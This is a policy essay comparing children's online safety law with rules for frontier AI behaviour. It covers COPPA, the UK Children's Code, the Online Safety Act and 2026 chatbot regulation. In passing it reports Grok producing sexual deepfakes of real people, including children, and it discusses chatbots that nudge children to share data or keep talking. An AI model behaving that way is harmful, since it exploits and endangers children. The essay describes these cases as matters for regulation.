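# What children's online safety law can teach the regulation of frontier AI behaviour

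## What are children's online safety laws, and why compare them with rules for AI models?

Children's online safety laws are statutes and official codes that limit what an online service may do to the children who use it. The oldest, from 1998, deals with personal data. Later ones regulate the product itself, including its default settings, the videos it recommends to a 13-year-old, and whether an adult stranger can message that child. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for websites, games and social media, but children now talk to AI chatbots as well, and the laws have started to cover those too. This extension has made the laws interesting to people with no particular concern for childhood, because comparatively few other laws govern how a software company's product must treat a user. It is not yet clear which parts of these laws could govern the behaviour of general AI models.

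### Three families of law

Privacy law came first. The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, implemented it through a rule that took effect in April 2000. The rule covers websites and online services directed to children under 13, and any other operator with actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child of that age. The Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which amended the original, requires these operators to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's data. Operators must also let parents see and delete the data they hold, and may not require more data than an activity reasonably needs as a condition of taking part. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers to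 the definition of personal information. Almost none of these requirements concern the content a service presents to children, so a website could comply in full and still be unsuitable for a ten-year-old.

Design codes also grew out of data protection law, but they govern how a company builds its service. Later codes mostly follow the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code. It came into force on 2 September 2020 with a 12-month transition period, according to *Background to the Children's Code* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its 15 standards apply to online services "likely to be accessed by children", which include search engines, streaming services and news sites that aren't aimed at children. *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), which the UK's culture ministry (DCMS) prepared for Parliament,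 emphasises default settings that protect the user. For example, profiling must be off by default for children. The code governs the use of a child's data to choose which articles appear in a feed, but not the content of those articles. A growing number of US states are advancing their own codes, and Australia has begun work on a binding code similar to the UK's, according to *Why businesses must rethink their approach to young people's data*, a survey of the field by the law firm Freshfields.

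A safety duty is a legal duty to take proportionate steps against the harms identified on a service. It need not involve personal data. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires companies to assess risks and to run systems that reduce illegal content and content harmful to children. Freshfields notes that the EU's Digital Services Act does not define categories of harmful content. Its Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. Australia combines industry codes under its own Online Safety Act of 2021 with a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025. Sir Jeremy Wright, the UK minister responsible when the government first set out its policy in 2019, told a House of Lords hearing (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026) that the government chose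 a general duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts for platforms because a list in this field is out of date almost as soon as it is written. The same concern applies to any list of rules for AI models, which change faster than social media ever did.

### The model and the product

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Members of the public usually use such a model through a product built on it, and many products can be built on the same model.

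Suppose three companies pay to use the same frontier model. One sells a homework app. Its software sends each pupil's question to the model with hidden instructions to explain the method, not write the essay, and keep to school subjects. Another sells a companion chatbot, an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its hidden instructions give the model a name and a personality, and its software stores what the user said last week so that the model can bring it up again. The third sells a programming tool that lets the model read files and run commands on an engineer's computer. All three products use the same trained model, but their audiences and likely harms have little in common.

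Here, "provider" means both the company that builds the model and the company that offers a service to users, which are sometimes the same firm. When they are separate, the model's provider decides, through training, what the model will tend to refuse in every product. The companion app's provider decides whether to check ages, how much the system remembers and what happens after three hours of continuous chat. A duty to suggest a break therefore makes sense for the companion app but would be a nuisance in the programming tool. A duty to refuse requests for sexual images of children makes most sense at the level of the model, because otherwise every new app would have to add its own safeguard, and some would not.

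Current law mostly applies to the product. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and its *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that whether the act covers a chatbot depends on features such as whether people can interact with other users through it and whether it searches several websites. Coverage does not depend on which model the chatbot uses. But products can be hard to sort by type. In *Talking to machines* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines AI assistants and AI companions largely by their marketing. Companies sell assistants as functional tools for tasks and learning, and companions as sources of friendship, romance or emotional support. eSafety adds that the boundary is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss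 an assistant that a lonely teenager uses for companionship.

A behavioural duty is a legal duty about what an AI system says or does to people, rather than how a company builds or documents it. For example, a law might require a chatbot to point suicidal users towards human help. Requirements to publish a summary of the training data or to keep records of safety tests are not behavioural duties, although they may help someone find out how the system behaves.

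### Why children's law

Children's online safety law is worth comparing with rules for AI models mainly because it has a track record. For more than 25 years, regulators have set rules for mass-market digital products to protect a group poorly placed to protect itself, and companies have complied, evaded, sued and redesigned their products in response. Regulators have often had to act before the science was settled. *The Kids Aren't Alright Online* (Collins and Wilsmann, 2025), a paper from the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes the research on whether social media harms young people's mental health as largely inconclusive. Freshfields expects that proving a platform's design caused psychological harm will be a common obstacle in enforcement. Anyone who writes rules for AI behaviour faces much the same lack of proof.

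The two subjects have also begun to overlap, because children use general chatbots. On 24 November 2026 the UK regulator published new research under the heading Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. As an online safety education group reports in Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The figure for adults was 64%, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, and 35% of the child users were on a chatbot daily. (The two accounts disagree about ages: Telecompaper attach the 81% to 11- to 17-year-olds only.)

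Among the children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Children could give more than one reason, so these groups overlap. If the 81% figure for chatbot use holds for the whole age range, about one in fourteen of all children online used chatbots for company or someone to talk to.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from the companionship figure. Ofcom measured reported use, not harm, and a child can enjoy a made-up conversation without growing attached to the software. On the other hand, as Children of the Digital Age point out, a child who asks for personal advice may not think of it as company. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are*, which covers an earlier UK survey, found that 23% of the children who had used a chatbot had asked one for advice, on anything from clothes to mental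 health, and 15% said they would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person. The two surveys used different wording, so they can't be read as a trend, but they do suggest that 9% is nearer the bottom than the top of the range for personal use.

The same day, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions that looks beyond individual harmful messages. Children of the Digital Age gives an example of harm that could build up over many messages. A child repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. No single reply is objectionable, but the child gradually stops talking to the friends. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens or what effects it has. Laws designed for posts and feeds, where a regulator can point to the offending item, are poorly suited to this kind of harm, and a behavioural duty would add the most here.

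### Four tests for a mechanism

A mechanism that works for children's online services may be useless for a frontier model, and some mechanisms have not worked especially well for children. Four tests help to sort the useful mechanisms from the rest.

One test of a regulatory mechanism is whether it changes a company's conduct or only its paperwork, since a company can write a good risk assessment and then release its product as planned. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, accepted this standard before a House of Commons committee in October, when he described the next phase of online safety work as a matter of changing behaviour and not just of fines or keeping score (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). The standard is harder to apply. At the Lords hearing in November the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's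 exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's child safety duties took effect. Wright replied that online harms keep multiplying, so unchanged exposure may not mean the act is failing. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to devise the duty-of-care approach, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning. Both Wright and Woods acknowledged a stake in the act. Woods's point about timing is fair, but Wright's argument could be used to excuse almost any result unless someone can say what would have happened without the law. To pass this test, a mechanism needs evidence from a comparison, such as of the same service before and after a rule, or in one country with the rule and another without.

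A rule also needs someone outside the company who can check whether the company obeys it. For social media, this is fairly simple. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) sets out a plan to create fictional accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and observe what each service recommends to them. Data duties are harder to check from outside because the evidence sits on the company's own servers. Chatbots fall somewhere in between. Anyone can open a conversation and read the reply, but one good answer proves little, because replies vary with the wording of the question and everything the user has typed before, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. A five-minute test will also miss harm that builds up over weeks.

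Some mechanisms work only if the provider knows who the user is. COPPA's duties apply to a general service once it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13, and according to Collins and Wilsmann, platforms most often avoid them by claiming to have no such knowledge. Age limits in terms of service are a weak substitute. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 young people reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The UK's Children's Code, as DCMS describe it in the memorandum, lets companies either establish age with a certainty that suits the risk or give every user the protections meant for children. This choice matters for frontier models because a company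 that supplies a model to other firms' apps often receives only text, with no account, name or date of birth for the person who typed it.

The last test is whether a mechanism still works when harm is rare or falls on people other than the user. Most children's online safety law deals with fairly common harms to the child using the service. Much of the concern about frontier models is that one user in many millions will get help with harming others, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers. Parental consent and break reminders would not stop that user, who would also turn off any protective defaults.

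The usual ways of measuring success can also easily miss rare harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in every 100,000 children who use it. A service with 10 million young users would have 100 victims. It would take about 50 surveys the size of Ofcom's, each with about 2,000 children, to include one victim on average. A survey of users would not find any victims who had never used the service.

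## How does a design code turn a principle into design duties?

The UK's Children's Code starts from the principle that companies should give real weight to children's interests when they design a service, and turns it into instructions as specific as switching location tracking off. A rule on how AI models behave would also have to turn a value most people share into requirements that engineers can implement and regulators can check.

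### From the statute to the standards

Parliament left the content of the code almost entirely to the regulator. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO, to write standards of age-appropriate design for online services likely to be accessed by children. It defined those standards as whatever the Commissioner considered desirable with children's best interests in mind. Baroness Kidron, who sponsored the amendment that created this duty, also founded the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online.

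The ICO's code, *Age appropriate design* (2022), explains how existing data protection law applies to children and created no new offence. That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already required companies to process personal data fairly. The ICO derived design duties from this requirement, for example the duty to provide protective defaults. Children may understand less than adults about the risks of handing over data, and many never change the settings a service starts with. A company that hides the protection in a menu a 12-year-old will never open is therefore not processing her data fairly, so the protective setting has to be the default.

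The code covers a service if children (anyone under 18) are more likely than not to use it. The ICO considers how much the service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. Once children form a substantive and identifiable group of users, the service meets the test, whether or not the company wanted them. A company that thinks its service falls outside the code should record its reasons, and must reconsider if significant numbers of children use the service. The most popular chatbots almost certainly meet the test, given how many children Ofcom found using them.

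The act exempts preventive and counselling services from the code. An app that specifically offers counselling to children is therefore exempt, but a general wellbeing app is not. A company that sold its chatbot as a counsellor for teenagers might argue that the code does not apply to it.

The first standard, the best interests of the child, comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes those interests "a primary consideration". On its own the standard would settle few design questions, because a company may still pursue profit and sometimes has to weigh one child's interests against another's. However, the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

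### What the standards require

The other 14 standards are more specific, to varying degrees. Those on data minimisation, data sharing and geolocation limit what a company collects and who sees it. Those on transparency, parental controls and online tools cover what a child can find out and do, and include a visible sign when a parent is monitoring. Companies must uphold their own published policies, and makers of connected toys must build in the means to comply with the code. The standard on age-appropriate application gives companies the choice between establishing users' ages and protecting everyone. According to the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code*, a company needs to know only whether a user is a child to set the privacy defaults, but some other standards, including the one on nudging, recommend different designs for different age bands. The remaining five standards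 affect product design the most.

The standard on default settings requires high privacy unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Other users cannot see a child's data until the child chooses to share it, and the company uses only the data its service needs to function. Almost any company can claim that its service needs the data, so the ICO separates the core service from the extras, expects a separate choice for each extra, and warns that it will look closely at generous definitions of the core. In a music app, for instance, searching for a track and recommending songs from past listening are separate elements. Privacy settings must also survive software updates, and a child who relaxes a setting should generally be able to do so for a single session.

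Profiling means the automated use of personal data to analyse or predict things about a person, such as what they will want to watch next. It must be off by default too, with a separate switch for each purpose. The ICO allows exceptions that serve the child, such as profiling that detects a disabled child's need for subtitles. When profiling is on, the company is responsible for what it recommends, including videos made by other users. If it cannot keep harmful recommendations away from children, it must prevent them from turning profiling on.

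A nudge technique is a design feature that steers users towards the choice the designer prefers. The ICO's examples include a large green "yes" beside a small-print "no", and a low-privacy option that takes one click when the private one takes six. The standard bans nudges that lead children to give up unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections. The ICO's April 2019 announcement of the draft, reproduced in WiredGov's *ICO launches consultation on Code of Practice to help protect children online*, also ruled out nudging children to stay on a service longer than they had intended, but the final headline standard leaves this out.

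The code instead covers time spent on a service under detrimental use of data. Companies must not use children's data in ways that research has shown to harm children's wellbeing, or that go against industry codes or government advice. The ICO says it is not an expert in children's health and relies on other bodies. The UK's Chief Medical Officers had advised technology companies to take a precautionary approach and remove addictive features while research continued. The ICO concluded that features that use a child's data to make it hard to leave a service probably breach the fairness principle. For example, a game should not offer a child personalised advantages for playing longer, or suggest that the child will lose out by stopping.

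This standard relies on advice from others, which suits a fast-moving technology. If the Chief Medical Officers issued advice on AI companions, it would count under the standard without anyone amending the code. But the standard covers only features that use personal data, so an endless feed that is identical for every user would probably fall outside it.

A company must record its reasoning in a data protection impact assessment before it launches any service in scope, and again before any significant change in how the service processes data. The company describes its use of data, consults children or parents where it can, and rates each risk by likelihood and severity. The ICO's list of harms extends well beyond privacy to grooming, compulsive use and lost sleep. If the company finds a high risk that it is not reducing, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Publishing the assessment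 is good practice but not required, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the assessment changed the product. The ICO has examined an assessment for one chatbot, Snap's My AI.

### A code that courts must consider

Under Part 5 of the Data Protection Act 2018, failing to follow the code does not in itself make a company liable in court. But courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, and so must the ICO when it judges whether a company has complied with the GDPR.

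Suppose a game shows children's locations to strangers by default. The ICO can fine the company for processing the data unfairly, and can use the code to reach that finding, but it cannot fine the company for breaching the code's geolocation standard itself. The fine can be up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In practice, a company may choose a design that departs from the code but must be ready to justify it. The Online Safety Act gives companies more certainty, because following Ofcom's codes counts as meeting the underlying duty (a safe harbour). California wrote its own version of the Children's Code into statute in 2022 and soon had to defend it in court.

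UK law has also contained part of the principle itself since 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended the GDPR's article on data protection by design. Companies whose services children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support those children, and must take account of their different needs at different ages. The ICO updated its guidance on children's data in May to reflect the change, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* (2026). It has not updated the code to address AI systems, as the communications scholar Posos Devrani (2026) points out in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*.

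### What companies changed

The most direct evidence on whether the code changed products comes from two studies by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, which produced the code. The Digital Futures for Children centre published both studies. The London School of Economics (LSE) runs the centre jointly with 5Rights, a charity whose founder had championed the code. These ties don't make Wood's counts wrong, and he is open about their weaknesses, but they are a reason to look closely at his method.

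The first study, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), reviewed public announcements by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap from 2017 to early 2024 and found 128 changes related to children's privacy or safety. Sixty-three were changes "by default", which protect a child without anyone having to act. Another 37 were tools that a user has to switch on, such as parental controls, 21 provided information, and 7 improved support, such as ways to report a problem. The busiest year was 2021, when the code took full effect, with 42 changes. The increase was clearest in the default changes, with 12 in the four years before 2021 and 25 in 2021 alone. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began giving new users under 16 a private account.

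Wood infers the cause from the timing and type of the changes. He found only five references to legislation in the announcements, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none to the Children's Code. Snap's changes peaked in 2023, not 2021. Only eight of the 50 companies he wrote to replied, and they gave limited information. His team heard privately of other changes, some major, that companies had never announced. A single entry in his count could be a large redesign or a small adjustment. He did not compare the UK with a country that had no code, and he recommends that companies state where each change applies, which suggests that many had not. Still, most of the burst of new default settings came in the summer and early autumn before a September deadline for such settings, and it would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

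Wood's second study covers 2024 to 2026 and 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. According to the executive summary, the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), he again combined public sources with direct requests to platforms, five of which replied. He recorded 108 changes. This total isn't comparable with the earlier 128 because the periods and platforms differ, but he compared the types of change at the same four companies. Their largest category shifted from defaults to tools, led by parental controls.

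At other social media, streaming, gaming and AI services, by contrast, most of the recorded changes were still defaults, notably age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Posos Devrani reports that 46 of the 70 platforms had at least one such method. Eleven relied only on asking users their age, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026).

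The difference between a default and a tool matters because a parental control doesn't protect anyone until a parent finds it, understands it and turns it on. Wood's first study cited evidence that few parents use such controls and that the controls do not work especially well. LSE reports that by 2026 there was still little independently audited evidence on how many parents use them or how well they work.

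It is less clear why the big four changed course. The 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* treats the shift as a retreat, in which optional tools leave risky but profitable defaults untouched. Posos Devrani suggests that these companies may instead have already built their main defaults and moved on to measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify. Counting new changes cannot settle this, because a default such as Instagram's private accounts can protect teenagers for years without adding to later totals. A company that had finished setting protective defaults would therefore look the same as one that had lost interest. To tell them apart, someone would have to list the risky features that still lack a protective default.

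The UK government evidently thinks some do. In its 2026 response to a consultation, it confirmed new default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds against infinite scrolling and overnight use of social media, along with further action on chatbots. Wood relied on other people's research to assess whether children are any safer, and concluded that significant risks persist.

### A code for the life of an AI system

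In March 2025 the charity 5Rights Foundation published its *Children & AI Design Code*, a voluntary code for anyone who builds or uses an AI system that affects children. Alexandra Evans did much of the drafting. The named contributors include Sonia Livingstone, director of the Digital Futures for Children centre; Jun Zhao, an Oxford computer scientist; two directors from the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE; and Steve Wood. The two directors' involvement does not mean that the IEEE has adopted the code. Some contributors stayed anonymous, but none of those named is listed as working for a company that builds frontier models. Support for the code comes mainly from academics, lawyers, standards experts and campaigners.

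The AI code keeps the basic method of the Children's Code, in which a company looks for risks to children early and designs around them. It applies this method across nine stages: preparation, intentions, data, development, deployment, monitoring, transparency, user reports and redress, and retirement. Each stage has a checklist of actions that people with the right skills and authority must carry out.

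The main change is that the duties no longer depend on the use of personal data. A system must be safe, fair, reliable and developmentally appropriate, among other criteria. The code also asks teams to consider the supply chain throughout, which matters when one company trains a model and another sells the app. The retirement stage, which has no counterpart among the 15 standards, could matter a good deal for companion chatbots, since shutting one down may remove something a child has talked to every day for a year.

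No regulator enforces the AI code, and 5Rights Foundation acknowledges that the method depends on companies answering its questions directly and in good faith.

*A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, by Addae, Rogachova and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada (2026), does something similar for privacy alone. It matches principles from European, US and Canadian law to the stages of a language model's life, from data collection to continuous validation, and applies the scheme to an AI tutor for under-13s. The researchers note that most of the existing rules were built for traditional systems, not for models that adapt. Deletion rules, for example, are hard to apply because traces of what a child typed may be spread across a model's parameters, where there is no single record to erase.

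### Default settings for a general chatbot

Suppose a 14-year-old uses a general chatbot for homework and sometimes for company. Applied to four of the chatbot's features, the standards of the Children's Code would lead to roughly these settings:

| Feature | Setting on a child's account | Basis in the Children's Code | What the setting does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conversations | Off, unless the child turns it on for one session or permanently | Default settings; profiling | Traces in a model trained on the conversations |
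| Persona | Plain assistant, with no romantic characters on the menu | Nudging, but only if the persona draws out personal data | Flattery, and role-play that the user requests |
| Unprompted messages | Off, including messages triggered by inactivity | Profiling; detrimental use of data | The wording of messages the child opts into |
| Appeals to keep talking | No on-screen prompts to stay | Detrimental use of data, if the appeal relies on it | How the model replies to a goodbye |

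The code's duties are easiest to apply to a chatbot's memory. The chatbot can answer today's question without last week's conversation, so memory is not part of the core service. Permission to train on the child's conversations would need a separate switch. Anyone can check the memory setting in two minutes by mentioning a dog's name in one conversation and asking for it in the next.

If a child mentions self-harm on Monday, a chatbot with no memory cannot take it into account on Tuesday. The code allows a different default if there is a compelling reason, so a company could use its impact assessment to justify keeping a narrow safety record.

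Unprompted messages are also fairly simple, as long as ordinary software decides when to send them. The ICO already lists notifications timed to respond to inactivity among practices that may harm children.

A chatbot's persona is harder to regulate. The default settings standard concerns privacy, so it gives a regulator little power over the chatbot's character. A company can remove romantic characters from its menu, but a user can still ask the ordinary assistant to play a boyfriend, and whether it does so depends largely on its training.

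The nudge standard is also hard to apply, for a different reason: the ICO defines a nudge by the designer's preferred path, but a chatbot can lead children down a path no designer chose. Addae and colleagues warn that systems designed to seem friendly and trustworthy can encourage children to share too much. If a company scripted its chatbot to ask every child which school they attend, this would be an obvious nudge towards sharing unnecessary data. But the model might instead ask because the people who rated its answers during training preferred warm, curious replies. A regulator could reply that the company chose the training method and released the result. It would be safer to write the standard around what the system does, so that applying it doesn't depend on whether a designer chose the behaviour.

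Appeals to keep talking fit the code worst. The final nudge standard does not cover them, and a model that answers every goodbye with another question may need no stored data about the child. The company also has no setting that turns this behaviour off. It can retrain the model or add a hidden instruction not to discourage users from leaving, but both methods may only make the behaviour rarer. Suppose testers say goodbye 1,000 times and the model responds with 12 appeals to keep talking, a rate of 1.2%. At that rate, a million goodbyes a day from children would lead to 12,000 appeals.

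A new standard would therefore have to define the behaviour and set a tolerable rate for it. The definition would have to allow for legitimate cases, such as a tutor that ends with a question to check that a child has understood fractions. The standard would also have to require companies to repeat the test before each release. The Children's Code requires a company to preserve a child's settings when it updates its software, but a new version of a model can respond differently to a goodbye even when every setting is unchanged.

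For now, the standard on upholding published policies may be the closest the Children's Code comes to a behavioural duty. The ICO applies it to commitments about a service's content and other aspects of the service, and expects companies to have systems for keeping those commitments. If a company promised that its chatbot would never discourage a child from logging off but had no adequate way to ensure this, the ICO could treat its collection of the child's data as unfair, though the company could reduce that risk by promising less.

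## What do online safety duties require, and do they reach AI chatbots?

The duties in the UK's Online Safety Act apply to what users encounter on a service, whereas the Children's Code depends on the use of personal data. The act therefore comes closer to a behavioural duty. However, Parliament wrote it for social media and search engines, and a scandal over AI-generated images in January 2026 showed that it did not cover everything a chatbot could do.

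### From scope to penalty

Under the act, companies work through a sequence of questions. Suppose a companion app lets users invent characters and publish them for others to chat with, and it has become popular with 14-year-olds.

The company first has to work out whether the act covers the app. The act regulates user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography, and Ofcom applies it to any chatbot that meets one of those definitions or forms part of a service that does. This app is a user-to-user service because users can come across characters that other users made. For the act to apply, the app must also have a link to the UK, such as a significant number of British users, but the company does not need an office there.

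The company then assesses whether children can use the app. It may answer no only if its age checks normally keep children out, so a minimum age in the terms of service is not enough. If children can use the app, the child safety duties apply when a significant number of them do, or when it is the kind of app likely to attract them. If the company skips this assessment, the act treats the app as one that children are likely to use, so the duties apply.

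Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case page for an inquiry into the social network X, sets out the duties for a service of this type. The company must write one risk assessment for illegal content and another for harm to children. The first duty took effect in March 2025 and the second in July 2025, each a day before the matching safety duties. A company must also reassess the risks before it makes a significant change to the design of its service. Replacing the app's underlying model would presumably count, though the act does not mention models.

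The steps the company must take depend on the harm. For the most serious illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, the company must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the content, and must remove it swiftly once aware of it. The company must also use systems designed to keep children of any age away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For other harms to children, it must manage the risks that its own assessment identified, so a weak assessment weakens the duty. What counts as proportionate depends partly on the company's size and capacity.

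The company must keep a written record of each assessment and of the measures it has taken. Ofcom can demand information and penalise companies that don't respond. In September 2026, for example, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing breach, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

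### The safe harbour

Ofcom's codes of practice turn these broad duties into specific measures, including more than 40 to protect children. Section 49 of the act gives a safe harbour to companies that take the recommended measures. Companies may choose other measures, but they must then record how those measures meet the duties and be ready to defend them.

Critics such as the Online Safety Act Network, a British policy group, argue that this makes the codes a ceiling on what companies do. Suppose the companion app's risk assessment finds that some children stay up most of the night with one character and have stopped seeing their friends. If no measure in the codes deals with this, the company can implement every recommended measure and count as compliant without fixing the problem. It must still record the problem, because the safe harbour doesn't cover the risk assessment, but fixing it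 would cost money and bring no extra legal protection.

The argument for the safe harbour is that it gives companies certainty and makes enforcement workable. A company that could be fined 10% of its revenue for failing to be "proportionate" can reasonably ask what the word means, and a small company without lawyers can work through a list of recommended measures. Ofcom expects the act to cover more than 100,000 services, and it can check whether each one has adopted a recommended measure far more easily than it can prove that a company should have done something nobody had told it to do. Without section 49, the first very large fine would probably lead to years of litigation over proportionality.

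These arguments are strongest for well-known harms with tested remedies, such as comparing uploads with a database of known abuse images. They are weaker for AI products, whose risks can change faster than the codes. Ofcom has to consult on an amendment and submit it to a minister, who lays it before Parliament, so a code written for one generation of models could still protect companies after they have replaced those models twice. The most recent draft amendments reached the minister on 16 November 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

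A narrower safe harbour might keep most of the benefits. It would cover only the risks that a code addresses, leaving the company responsible for any other serious risk its own assessment had found. Companies would have less certainty than they do now and would be more tempted to avoid finding other risks.

### Fines and payments

By June 2026 Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, gives the most recent totals: 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

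Griffiths explains that Ofcom's early cases mostly concerned small services, the vast majority of them overseas. Some had deliberately incorporated in places where companies have to disclose little about themselves. Ofcom must show a continuing breach to get a court to block a site, and an unpaid fine alone isn't enough. A site can therefore avoid being blocked by shutting out British visitors while the case is live, then let them back in later. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay fines, partly because they usually have UK assets that bailiffs can seize.

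Enforcement aims to change conduct, so it can succeed even when fines go unpaid. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September did introduce age checks. But the early cases are weak evidence of how a company that builds frontier models would respond, because it is very different from a small pornography site and has the money to contest a fine for years.

### Chatbots outside the act

Ofcom (2026) said in a statement on 3 February 2026 that the act does not regulate a chatbot if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The government published its draft of the act in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, when the obvious problem was companies that carried other people's content, not software that wrote its own.

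Even when a chatbot is in scope, the main duties may not apply to much of what it writes, because they cover content that users share with each other or encounter through search results. The same words could be covered or not, depending on how they were produced or shared. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder from her parents. If the chatbot answers from its training alone, the answer falls outside those duties. If it searches the web first, the answer may be search content, from which the company has to protect her. If she posts the answer in a group chat, it becomes user-generated content.

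The pornography rules cover some chatbots that the other definitions miss. A chatbot that can generate pornographic images, for instance, needs highly effective age checks even if users can't share anything on it. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a law firm's guide, covers an Ofcom case against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot. The act therefore regulates pornographic content from a companion chatbot more fully than it regulates a chatbot telling a lonely child to stop trusting her parents.

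### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it in its own app or through an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public. In January 2026, reports emerged that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

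X responded quickly, and on 15 January Ofcom (2026) welcomed its statement that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. According to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*, the measures included restrictions on editing pictures of people in revealing clothing. X also limited image generation to paying subscribers and blocked some functions in places where the content is illegal.

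The investigation covered X but not the Grok app. An image on X counts as user-generated content once someone shares it. In the app, xAI's model could make the same image for one user in private, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could only examine whether xAI had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography.

Data protection law reached further. The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering both the development and the deployment of Grok. It is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A fake picture of a real person uses that person's data, so a 2018 law that does not mention chatbots allowed a regulator to examine how a company built its model.

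Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the Online Safety Act had given the government the tools to hold X to account. The act's effect is hard to separate from that of public anger and pressure from other governments, and the changes did not fully solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

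Ofcom's investigation has moved more slowly than X did. On 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed this. Ofcom made no finding on X's child safety duties, and it had not yet issued even a provisional decision on illegal content. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order companies to take interim action in urgent cases. The Grok episode is a fairly good argument for this power, since an image generator can produce many illegal pictures during a nine-month investigation.

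### The powers of April 2026

DW reported that in February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close the loophole and make all chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act. At the end of April two new acts added sections 216A and 214A to it. Each section allows a minister to write regulations that put duties on chatbots, but neither imposes such a duty directly.

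Section 216A deals with illegal material. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explained the clause to Parliament in March, says that ministers could extend the act to generative AI services it does not currently cover. The regulations could impose duties similar to the act's existing duties on illegal content. They could also let Ofcom demand information from these services, take enforcement action and write a code of practice for chatbots. Ministers could exempt some types of service or set a threshold for coverage. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that the power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. It could therefore cover both assistants and companions, however companies market them.

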